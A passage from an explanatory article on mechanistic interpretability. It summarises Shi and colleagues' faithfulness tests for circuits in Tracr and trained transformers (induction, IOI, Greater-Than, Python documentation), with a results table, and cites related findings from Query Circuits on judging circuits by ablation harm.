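- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt carries no information about the full model's score.
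- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

The tests covered two circuits in Tracr models, whose true mechanisms were known, and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
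| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the equivalence and independence tests, failing is more informative than passing. A circuit passes when the data don't provide enough evidence against it, so a small or noisy experiment makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. Too little data has the opposite effect in Kousar and Zia's fixed-margin test, where it widens the interval and makes the claim of equality fail.

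Shi and colleagues found that neither circuit was minimal, since they could remove about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

They also devised two looser tests that compare a circuit with 100 random ones. One measures whether the circuit matches the model better than most of them do, and the other whether removing it does more harm. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more harm than removing equally large random sets of connections from outside the circuit. The Python documentation circuit no longer passed when the random sets could include its own connections.

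When activations were replaced with those from an altered prompt, removing the entire model did less harm than removing only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This did not happen when activations were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

*Query Circuits* gives another reason for that caution. It compared several methods of finding circuits and scored both the circuits and what remained of the model without them. The circuits differed clearly in how well they reproduced the model, but the remainders scored uniformly low. On two of the benchmarks, the remainders did about as badly as random circuits. Testing only whether removing a circuit broke the behaviour would therefore have done little to distinguish good circuits from bad ones.
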